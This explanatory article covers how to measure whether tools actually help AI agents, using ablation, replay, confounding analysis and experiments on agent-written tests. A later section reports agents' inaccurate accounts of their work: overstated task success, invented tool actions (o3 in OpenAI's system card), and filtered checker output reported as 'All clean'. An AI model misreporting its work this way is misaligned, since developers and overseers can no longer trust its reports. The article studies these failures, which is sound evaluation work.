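# Tool usage and tool usefulness in AI agents: how to measure which tools help

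## What it means for an agent to use a tool and to be helped by it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, having software carry it out, and reading the result. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are functions that search the web, run code, query a database or edit a file. Anyone with a record of the run can count how often the agent called each tool. It is harder to establish whether a tool made the agent more likely to succeed, because that depends on what would have happened without the tool.

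*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food photograph. The agent wrote a short program, ran it and answered. The record of the run therefore includes a tool call, but the call added nothing. The program only reloaded and displayed the same photograph, without cropping or enlarging it, and a model with no tools answered correctly on its first try.

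### A coding agent with three tools

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a date function that crashes on 29 February. It has a shell, which runs any command on the computer; a code-search tool, which returns every line of the project that contains a given phrase; and a test runner, which runs the project's tests and lists the failures. The agent searches for the function's name and gets back lines from three files. It uses the shell to open one file and then to rewrite four lines, and runs the tests, two of which fail. It changes one more line, runs the tests again, sees them pass, then reports that the bug is gone and stops.

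That run contains six tool calls: one search, three shell commands and two test runs. A tool call is one request and its result, which Iskandar and Gamez (2026) write as a pair (r, o) in *Eta Given Delta*. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with the prompt, the model's reasoning, every request and result in order, and the final answer.

The agent's closing message is part of the trajectory and is weak evidence of success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the date function, the outcome is whether the repaired code passes the developer's tests.

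The scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, its tools and the loop that runs them. Many engineers call it the "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that some people use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms and says that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the scaffold together. A finding that a tool helps therefore holds for one model, in one scaffold, on one set of tasks. For example, code search may help a model that gets lost in large projects and do nothing for a model that runs its own search commands in the shell.

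### Four questions about the same tool

People who ask whether an agent "benefits from" its test runner may be asking any of four questions. Did the agent call it? Would the agent succeed less often without it? Did this particular call change this particular outcome? Would something that uses fewer resources have worked as well? The answers can differ, and each question needs its own comparison.

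An agent's trajectory shows whether, when and how often it calls a tool, so measuring usage doesn't require a second run. The usual summary is the call rate, the share of runs in which the agent calls an offered tool at least once. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools, points out that "call" needs a careful definition, because a request that returns nothing is a different event from a request that returns candidates, and the call rate depends on which event one counts. A call also does not mean that the agent used the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a set of 1,000 test tasks in fields such as medicine and law, gives separate labels to models that never call a tool they need and models that call it but ignore the result. The two failures can look alike in the final score.

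Dependence is how far an agent's success rate falls when the developer removes a tool without replacing it. Researchers measure it with an ablation, which compares two sets of runs on the same tasks, one with the tool and one without. An agent can adapt to the removal, however. Without the code-search tool, the coding agent can search through the shell, so its success rate may not change even if it had called the search tool in every run. That result would show that the agent doesn't depend on that tool, but it may still need to search.

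A second complication is that offering a tool can itself affect the agent. An ablation compares runs in which the scaffold offers the tool with runs in which it doesn't, and Zhang notes that names and descriptions in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if it never invokes what they describe. The availability effect is the change in success from offering a tool, whether or not the agent calls it.

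Neither set of runs shows whether the second test run made the date-function repair succeed. Two whole runs of the same task diverge within the first few steps, and after that they have no matching call to compare. To isolate the call's effect, the researcher has to use replay, which means returning to the moment just before the call, keeping the history up to that point, and continuing both with and without the call. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, applies this idea by having the model answer once from just before a stretch of tool use and once from just after it. The difference between the answers reflects the whole stretch, including any reasoning inside it, not just the returned result. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a chosen step from the same model and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

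An agent restarted from the middle of a failing run sometimes recovers without help, so a recovery after a repair may be luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests proposed repairs to failed runs, controls for this with a placebo that replays the agent's original action through the same restart procedure. It runs five continuations with the repair and five with the placebo, and credits the repair only with the difference.

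To test whether an agent could do as well without a given tool, evaluators should compare the tool with a specific substitute, such as a plain search command, a smaller tool, or more time. Zhang discusses a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which adding memory and skills appeared to help, but many of the gains vanished when the plain agent was allowed 15 steps per task instead of 10. The budgets were only approximately matched, and the plain agent also received trimmed-down web pages, so the extra steps may not fully explain its improvement. The original gains were still real and bear on whether to switch the additions on, while the longer runs tested whether using the same amount of computation in another way would help as much.

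### Usefulness as a difference between two outcomes

The notation statisticians use for drug trials also fits tool use. For one task, let Y(1) be the outcome with the tool and Y(0) the outcome without it, where the outcome is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails. The tool's effect on that task is Y(1) − Y(0), which is +1 if the tool turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it didn't change the outcome. The tool's usefulness is the average of this effect over all the tasks.

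A single run shows how an agent does with a tool or without it, but not both. Researchers can reset the task and run it again under the other condition, but the two results may also differ by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Each task therefore has one success rate with the tool and another without it, and the tool's usefulness is the average difference between these rates across tasks. A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of that difference.

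A researcher using this notation must also state whether the 1 means that the scaffold offers the tool or that the agent has to call it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran questions without web search, with a compulsory search, and with the model free to decide. On requests from real chat logs to describe people and things, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B scored 0.70 without search and 0.83 with compulsory search. When free to decide, it never searched and scored 0.70, so offering the tool did not help even though calling it did.

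### Ten tasks

Suppose the developer of the coding agent gives it ten bugs to fix, once with the code-search tool and once without. When the tool is available, the agent calls it on nine of the bugs. It fixes the tenth with or without the tool available. We assume for now that chance doesn't affect whether the agent fixes a bug.

| Number of tasks | Y(1), with the tool | Y(0), without the tool | Y(1) − Y(0) |
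|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | solved | solved | 0 |
| 2 | solved | failed | +1 |
| 1 | failed | solved | −1 |
| 2 | failed | failed | 0 |

Usage is 90%. Of ten tasks, the agent solves seven with the tool available and six without it, a net gain of one task, so usefulness is 0.1. Someone who read only the logs would find six successful runs that contain a search, but would not know that the agent would have succeeded in four of them without the tool.

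The net gain of one comes from two tasks the tool repaired and one it broke. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, call these rescue and harm. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, here 20% − 10%. A tool with one rescue and no harms would have the same average effect, as would a tool with four rescues and three harms. The first can stay as it is, but the second would be much more useful if the scaffold could offer it only where it helps. Xiao and colleagues tested a similar approach with a refresh, which makes an agent in a simulated household look at its surroundings again after the information it received was outdated or missing. A rule that predicted when a refresh would help raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successes in 300 episodes.

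Real agents show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues tested two agents that process images by writing code, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, running each one normally and then with an instruction to reason only in text. The table shows their results alongside the invented example. The results cover only the problems on which the agent called a tool.

| | Invented example | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|
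| Right with and without tools | 50% | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Repaired with tools | 20% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Broken with tools | 10% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 20% | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Net gain (percentage points) | +10 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Using tools changed DeepEyesV2's results on nearly one problem in five, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The comparison probably doesn't underestimate how much the tools help, because both agents had trained with tools and the text-only instruction put them in an unfamiliar situation.

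As Zhang shows, the "broken" row can include tasks that the agent failed by chance, as well as those that the tool harmed. If a tool does nothing and the agent solves each task half the time anyway, independent pairs of runs will show a breakage on a quarter of the tasks and a repair on another quarter. Even with three runs per task each way, the agent will do worse with the useless tool on about 34% of the tasks. So if the developer's ten-task table came from single runs, the one broken task could easily be noise, and so could the two repairs.

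### Why the difference matters

Every call takes tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and time. Guo and colleagues found no offsetting savings elsewhere. DeepEyesV2 generated 445 tokens per problem with tools and 413 without, and Thyme generated 272 and 259. Having to write calls in a particular format also hurts a model's performance. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) separates the harm done by the format and the calling procedure from the gain from running the tool. It finds that many apparent gains are on problems the model can already solve by reasoning alone. Those gains may not make up for the failures that the procedure causes.

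Tool calls can also make answers worse. When Wu and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B search before answering 500 of their requests, its average score rose from 0.61 to 0.76. They also sorted the answers into low, middle and high bands for factual accuracy. Searching moved 154 answers up, left 290 where they were and moved 56 down. Of those 56, 48 came from the 150 answers that were in the high band without search. For the stronger GPT-5.5, the average rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. Choosing the better-scoring answer for each request in hindsight, with or without search, would have given 0.94 with searches on only 39% of requests. Part of that improvement must be luck, since the better of two noisy scores tends to beat either one alone, but it suggests that search still mattered for some requests.

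Scaffold designers have to decide which tools to keep. Iskandar and Gamez gave a coding agent three sources of information about faulty software: system logs, the developers' chat and their issue tracker. When the agent ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, 125 of its 204 calls to these sources went to the chat and the tracker. It solved 8 of 25 tasks with those two sources and 9 without them, so a designer who looked only at usage would have had reason to keep two tools that did not increase the number of tasks solved.

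*AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in AI models, showed that tools can uncover relevant evidence without helping the investigating agent do its job better. In two thirds of the runs that offered one particular tool, the agent never called it. A technique that works well in isolation may therefore add nothing to a safety auditor's investigation.

A tool can also be useful because it lets an agent achieve the same success with fewer resources. If the coding agent would find the faulty function either way, Y(1) − Y(0) is zero, but a search that returns three lines may save it from reading three whole files. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) counts a run as wasteful if some feasible alternative does at least as well with fewer resources. It treats risk separately, because a command that deletes data uses very few tokens. In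 *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, using a signal from inside the model that predicts whether it needs the tool. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resources each call uses and the harm each error does, which success rates don't measure.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest control

Liu and Li rank methods by how directly they test cause and effect. The least direct methods measure indirect signs of progress, the next trace which information fed into an answer, and the most direct rerun the task with one event changed. The same principle gives a rough ranking of evidence about tools. More tightly controlled methods usually answer narrower questions, so rerunning the task is not always the method a developer needs.

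1. Logs give usage and compare nothing. Agents may also call tools more on harder tasks, which distorts any link between calls and success.
2. Agents' own reports, and the verdicts of model judges (language models that grade another model's steps), are opinions about a run without the tool that nobody carried out.
3. Ablation carries out that run. It is the natural test for whether to keep a tool, though everything after the first step is free to change. With several tools that overlap, Shapley values share out the credit by averaging what each tool adds over every order in which a developer could add them.
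4. Substitutes hold more in place. A read-only substitute, for example, shows the agent the information a tool revealed but performs none of its operations, which separates what a tool shows from what it does.
5. Altered results leave the agent's request as it was and blank or falsify what comes back, to test whether the agent relies on the content.
6. Replay holds the whole history fixed up to a chosen step and changes one thing there. It needs an environment that the researcher can restore exactly, which rules out many live websites and any action that nobody can undo.

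## What counts of tool calls can and cannot show

A developer who saves an agent's trajectories can already count its tool calls. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that logs usually also hold details such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. A short program can tally all of this for each tool.

### Five things to extract from a log

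The call rate is the easiest way to find a tool that the agent ignores. If an agent never calls its code-search tool in 500 runs, the search results can't have helped, though offering the tool may still have had an effect. The developer can check whether the tool's description is unclear or whether the agent gets the same information through the shell. A high call rate is harder to interpret, so call rates are a poor guide to which tools an agent should keep.

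The number of calls per run shows where tokens and time go, and whether an agent keeps repeating a command that fails. Counts are harder to compare between models, because one model may use two calls for work that another does in one. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) studied about 154,000 runs, most of them on coding tasks. They found that Claude models tend to write a small test script in one call and run it in the next, while GPT and Gemini models write and run it in a single command.

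If the agent's only tool is a shell, every call has the same name, so someone has to write rules to distinguish searches from edits. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, did this for 143,209 coding runs. They checked the rules on 500 actions against labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. The rules matched 82.4% of these labels for the type of action, but only 68.8% for whether the action created, edited or deleted a file.

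The timing of tool calls gives information that total counts don't. For example, a test checks the finished repair only if the agent runs it after the last edit. Badertdinov and Golubev's agents, using Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed their changes after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 66.8% at the highest setting tested.

Error rates can reveal a tool that always fails, or one that fails whenever the agent uses it in a particular way. But the raw rate is misleading because it includes calls that worked, such as a search command that returns an error code because it found nothing, or a test runner that returns one because a test failed. Gupta and colleagues excluded such cases and found that the file-writing tool they gave to Grok 4.2 failed about 44% of the time. The tool could only create new files inside the project folder. In 74% of the failures, the model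 tried to save a temporary script elsewhere, and in the other 26% it tried to overwrite an existing file. A developer could fix both problems without changing the model.

An agent can make errors and still complete its task. *StateMirror* (2026) searched 4,398 coding runs for "hallucinated" calls, which are based on false assumptions about the agent's environment. They appeared in 46.6% of failed runs, but also in 32.3% of successful ones.

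The fifth measure is whether a tool's output reappears in the final answer. The simplest version searches the answer for text that the tool returned. Liu and Li describe a more careful method, TRACER, which links each claim in an answer to the calls that support it and records whether the answer quotes, summarizes or draws an inference from their output. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of 191 tasks, reports the share of calls that its "evidence graph" credits, but only for successful runs, so the figure can't show whether credited calls distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

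If an agent rarely reuses a tool's output, as a database agent did with its translator's, the tool deserves a closer look, but it may still have helped. For example, a failing test may send the coding agent to a different file even if none of the test's output appears in the repair. Conversely, an agent may quote a search result when it would have answered correctly from memory.

### When harder tasks attract more calls

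Suppose an agent has 200 tasks, 100 easy and 100 hard. A tool raises the agent's chance of success by 10 percentage points on both kinds, from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. The agent decides when to call the tool, and calls it on 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a call | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
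| Runs without a call | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The agent called the tool on 100 tasks and solved 42 of them. Without the tool, it would have solved only 32 (16 easy and 16 hard), so the tool added 10 successes. Yet the tool looks seriously harmful in the log, where runs with a call succeed 42% of the time and runs without one 68%. This is because the agent called the tool on tasks where its success rate would otherwise have been 36 points lower than on the rest. The tool narrowed that gap by 10 points, leaving the 26-point difference in the log.

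Statisticians call this confounding because difficulty affects both whether the agent calls the tool and whether it succeeds. In this example, comparing easy tasks with easy tasks and hard tasks with hard tasks gives the right answer, because we know which tasks are hard and have assumed that, within each group, the agent's choice to call the tool doesn't depend on how likely it already was to succeed. Real logs rarely record difficulty this clearly, and an agent may call a tool because it has noticed a problem that isn't in the log.

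The bias can also make a tool look more helpful than it is. A coding agent usually calls the test runner after it has written a repair. Runs that end before then count as failures without a call, so even a useless test runner would look helpful.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a real example of this reversal in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had reported similar gaps, of 12.6% to 82.5%. These gaps alone do not show that long runs are a sign of an agent going wrong.

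Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Here the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs. This removes the difference in difficulty, but it compares different agents, and stronger agents may take more steps. So neither comparison shows whether an extra step helps. The same problem affects their finding that agents which wait longer before their first edit solve more tasks. The correlation is strong (0.68), but making a weak agent wait might not help it.

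*EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, gives a similar warning about its own figures. The number of calls an agent made doesn't show how many the task required, and both the type of task and the available tools can distort the link between calls and success.

### Do agents' own tests help them?

Coding agents often write new tests as they work, and most programmers would expect this to help. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) began with 3,000 existing runs, in which six models each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once. The tasks are real problems that users reported in Python projects. The scaffold gives the model only a shell, and its prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model. The researchers counted new test files and how often the agent ran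 them, but not the project's existing tests or quick checks typed straight into the shell.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a new test file | Test executions per solved task | Test executions per unsolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 4.82 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.67 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few to compare | too few to compare |
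| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 5.37 | 6.49 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 7.14 | 9.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.64 | 4.64 |

*The last two columns cover only tasks on which the agent wrote a test file.*

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many tasks as the top model, while Kimi K2 Thinking nearly always wrote one and solved fewer. So the models that test most don't necessarily solve the most tasks. This comparison can't show what effect the tests had, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 may write correct code more often on its first attempt, and Kimi K2 Thinking might do even worse without its tests.

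Comparisons within each model give conflicting evidence on whether testing helps. Five of the six models wrote test files slightly more often on the tasks they solved. But when agents had written test files, they ran them more on the tasks they failed, an average of 6.45 times against 4.82 on solved tasks. Agents have more reason to keep testing a repair that doesn't work, which could explain the second result. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that these comparisons don't estimate the effect of testing.

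Much of this testing was also closer to inspecting values than checking them. In the test files of the five models that wrote enough to analyse, lines that print a value outnumbered lines that check one. On solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's test files averaged about 20 such prints and five checks.

### Changing the instructions

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt and collected another 2,000 runs, one per task for each of four models. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. Each model attempted the same 500 tasks under both prompts, so task difficulty can't explain a difference in its totals between the two prompts.

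| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent switched as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% confidence interval for the change (percentage points) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
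| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

Gemini's 36.8% is low because it had already written test files on 310 of the 500 tasks, not because it failed to follow the instruction. It switched to writing them on 184 of the other 190.

The totals changed by 0 to 13 tasks out of 500, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Resource use changed much more. Kimi K2 Thinking made 35.4% fewer calls to the model and read about half as many tokens, and DeepSeek also made fewer calls. GPT-5.2 made 5.5% more calls. Gemini's small changes could all be due to chance.

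A result that is not statistically significant can still be consistent with a real effect, as Kimi's is. Its outcome changed on 99 tasks, with 56 going from solved to unsolved and 43 going the other way. If the instruction made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would turn up about 23% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. But to pass the usual 5% threshold, the split would have had to reach 60 to 39, a net loss of 21 tasks, and more than that after allowing for the four models the researchers tested. If the instruction really made Kimi solve 10 fewer tasks in every 500, an experiment of this size would usually miss it. The confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of effects that fit the data, from 32 fewer solved tasks to six more.

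A developer who pays for Kimi's tokens might still accept that risk to halve the input, but one who needs every possible bug fixed probably shouldn't.

Equal totals can also hide changes in which tasks are solved. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others when the prompt changed. The new prompt may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, or the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so we can't tell how many of the 54 results would have changed if GPT-5.2 had tried again with its original instructions.

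The experiment also discouraged tests without making them impossible. All the models still had a shell, so they could run the project's existing tests or type a quick check without saving it to a file. Neither would count as a new test file. The results therefore concern an instruction about new test files, and are little help in predicting how an agent would do if it couldn't test its code at all.

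The models did not always comply. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote test files on 151 of the 500 tasks, including 148 where it had written them under the original prompt. Those 148 seem to have been harder than average. Kimi had solved 53% of them under the original prompt, compared with 68% of the 340 tasks on which it later stopped writing tests. For DeepSeek the gap was smaller, 59% against 63%. So even in this experiment, if a researcher sorted the new runs by whether they contained a test file, differences in task difficulty would again distort the comparison. The safe comparison is between the two instructions, over all 500 tasks.

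Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone. For three of the four models, the old and new runs also used slightly different versions of the scaffold, and some runs used a different model provider.

### Different habits, same score

Gupta and colleagues' study covers far more runs, from 38 models in one scaffold, with five attempts at each task. A model judge labelled each tool call by its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified, but they tested their code differently. Opus turned to the project's own tests in the second half of a run, and most of its late calls ran them. Gemini ran its own throwaway scripts for almost the whole run and used the project's tests only at the end.

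The researchers also rebuilt the code after each edit and measured how much of a known correct repair it contained. In successful runs, 14.2% of the Gemini edits that changed this measure lowered it, compared with 9.4% for Opus and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, which solved 80.2% of tasks.

Differences like these are too consistent to be noise. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other, using six measures such as the number of actions and test runs. In 96.7% of pairs, the two agents differed clearly on at least three measures. When the researchers compared two halves of one agent's runs, this happened less than 1% of the time.

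These findings are descriptive. No experiment removed Gemini's throwaway scripts or made it test as Opus does, so the equal scores don't show that the two styles work equally well. Each model might depend heavily on its own habits or not at all.

Gupta and colleagues did test some of their other conclusions by changing a condition. When they lifted the memory and time limits on a set of command-line tasks, success rates rose by roughly 5–10%. They also found that one benchmark's public files let agents look up future versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Comparing scores with and without that history showed that access to it had inflated some scores by up to 6.9%. Their broader claim, that much of the gap between published and reproduced scores comes from friction between model and scaffold, is weaker. Their scaffold differs from others in several ways at once, so we can't tell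 from a good overall score which differences mattered.

### Why logs are still worth reading

Logs are still worth analyzing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that logs give information that success rates can't, at far lower cost than running more evaluations. For example, Chen and colleagues downloaded their 3,000 original runs from a public leaderboard, whereas the 2,000 new ones cost about $1,600. Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that logs are enough by themselves.

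Logs can also cover the requests that users make, which benchmark tasks may not resemble. Badertdinov and Golubev warn that agents' habits on a benchmark may not carry over to real use. A company usually can't rerun a customer's request with one tool removed, especially if the agent has already sent an email or changed a database. But it can see from its logs that a tool has failed every time since the last update.

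Experiments also need logs. GPT-5.2's unchanged score would mean very little if the model had ignored the instruction to write tests, but Chen and colleagues checked the trajectories and found that it had not.

Logs are perhaps most useful for suggesting what to test next. When an agent keeps failing, Dubois and colleagues recommend replacing a vague question about the cause with something a program can search for, such as "command not found", which points to a missing tool. They add that this kind of exploration doesn't provide rigorous evidence, so the next step is to supply the tool and run the tasks again. In the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%.

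## What agents report about their tools, and what model judges conclude

Many developers read only the message an agent writes when it finishes. Suppose the coding agent that repaired the date function ends with "I ran the tests, they all pass, and the code search led me straight to the bug." The agent is claiming that it called the test runner, that the test runner found no failures, and that the code search helped.

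A developer can check the first two against the log, which records the call and its result. The third is only an opinion, because the agent has not tried the repair without the code search.

### How often work reports are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with the records of ordinary programming work. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went beyond them in an identifiable way. A missing test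 alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and they left a claim unresolved if the records couldn't settle it.

By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. Most individual claims were faithful, though. The published percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 clearly labeled claims in the study's detection results were unfaithful, or about one in five. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had opted into logging, so the rates may differ for company code.

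The researchers built their categories from a separate set of 339 claims that the agent conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The shares below therefore describe only errors that users noticed.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent updates one form and reports that all changes are in place, but other controls on the page needed the same change |
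| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent adds four files to an existing six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blames one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent says its fix is in a set of changes that the developers had merged an hour before the fix existed |

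*A claim can fall into more than one category.*

These categories contain eleven subtypes, two of which concern tool use most directly. The agent misreported its actions in 13 claims and the result of a check in 21. For example, one agent said it had updated a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only added the line that makes the tooltip available. Another agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The log was accurate, but the agent's command had removed part of the result, so a developer would have had to read the command as well as the output to notice this.

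These two subtypes cover at most 34 of the 339 claims, or about 10%. More often, the agent did the work but overstated what it had achieved. One agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A list of tool calls wouldn't reveal this error, because the test ran and passed.

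None of the eleven subtypes covers claims that a tool helped. The closest subtype contains 25 unsupported causal explanations, in which agents named a cause without evidence that isolated it.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding trajectory and instructions based on their categories. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, compared with 80.42% when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. With the simple request, the model caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

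Whether some of the false alarms count as false depends on how strict the reader is. In one, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never checked for the file, but the researchers accepted it because the command normally creates that file. The researchers wrote the categories and the labels, which may favour a detector that follows those categories.

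### Tool actions that never happened

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. To measure this, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors. With broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't overcome, the rates were 47% and 17%. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

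OpenAI designed these tests to provoke the problem. In a sample of ordinary conversations, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception of any kind in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of the newer model's.

A real tool call can also be misleading. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour that the company found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and regards as deceptive. If the name is accurate, the log would correctly show a call to the calculator, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the task needed arithmetic.

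### Reasons given afterwards

Agents can also explain why they called a tool, but the explanation may leave out what led to the call. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave an agent a simulated door and two keys that both opened it. The agent could inspect a key first, although this only repeated information already in the prompt. Yin ran each version of the task twice, changing only the order in which the prompt listed the two tools. The agent inspected a key in 9 of 12 runs when inspection was listed first, but in 1 of 12 when opening was listed first. It opened the door in all 24 runs, so inspecting a key did not improve its success rate.

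Yin then returned to four of the finished runs and asked the agent, twice for each run, why it had made its first move. Each time, it cited caution if it had inspected a key and the information in the prompt if it had opened the door directly. It never mentioned the order of the tools, but it had seen only one order in each run and so couldn't compare them. Eight answers from one model are too few to show how often this happens, but an agent's statement that it checked "to be safe" is weak evidence that the check was needed.

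In another of Yin's experiments, the agent inspected a key in 14 runs. In three of those runs, it had already written which key would work.

### Calling a tool after judging it useless

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between what agents conclude about a tool and what they do next. They gave seven agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that take two facts to answer. In some runs, they replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. They asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful or useless. This exchange wasn't part of the real run, so it couldn't affect what the agent did.

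The agents called the unrelated results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most of them kept searching. After five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

To test whether the agents expected the next search to succeed, the researchers also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B estimated a higher chance of success for answering immediately, but it answered immediately at only 32 of them.

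Telling the agents in the prompt to answer after five useless results worked only partly. Changing the scaffold so that an agent could only answer after five verdicts of "useless" in a row worked better. With this change, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over six conditions that ranged from a working search tool to one that always failed. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed its evidence unaided, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

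A long series of calls doesn't show that the agent found the tool useful, even by its own judgement. This gap probably varies with the kind of failure. Unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognise, and when the researchers used pages on the right topic with the relevant facts removed, the agents judged 76–97% of them useless. The cutoff of five suits this experiment, in which a search tool that recovered did so after at most three failures, but with a real search engine it might make the agent give up too early.

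### Asking agents whether they need a tool

Zhang and colleagues asked about results the agent had already seen. Agents do much worse when they have to predict whether they will need a tool.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured the need for tools separately for each of four small models. They had each model attempt every problem ten times without tools, and counted the tool as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Whether a model called the tool did not match its measured need on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions.

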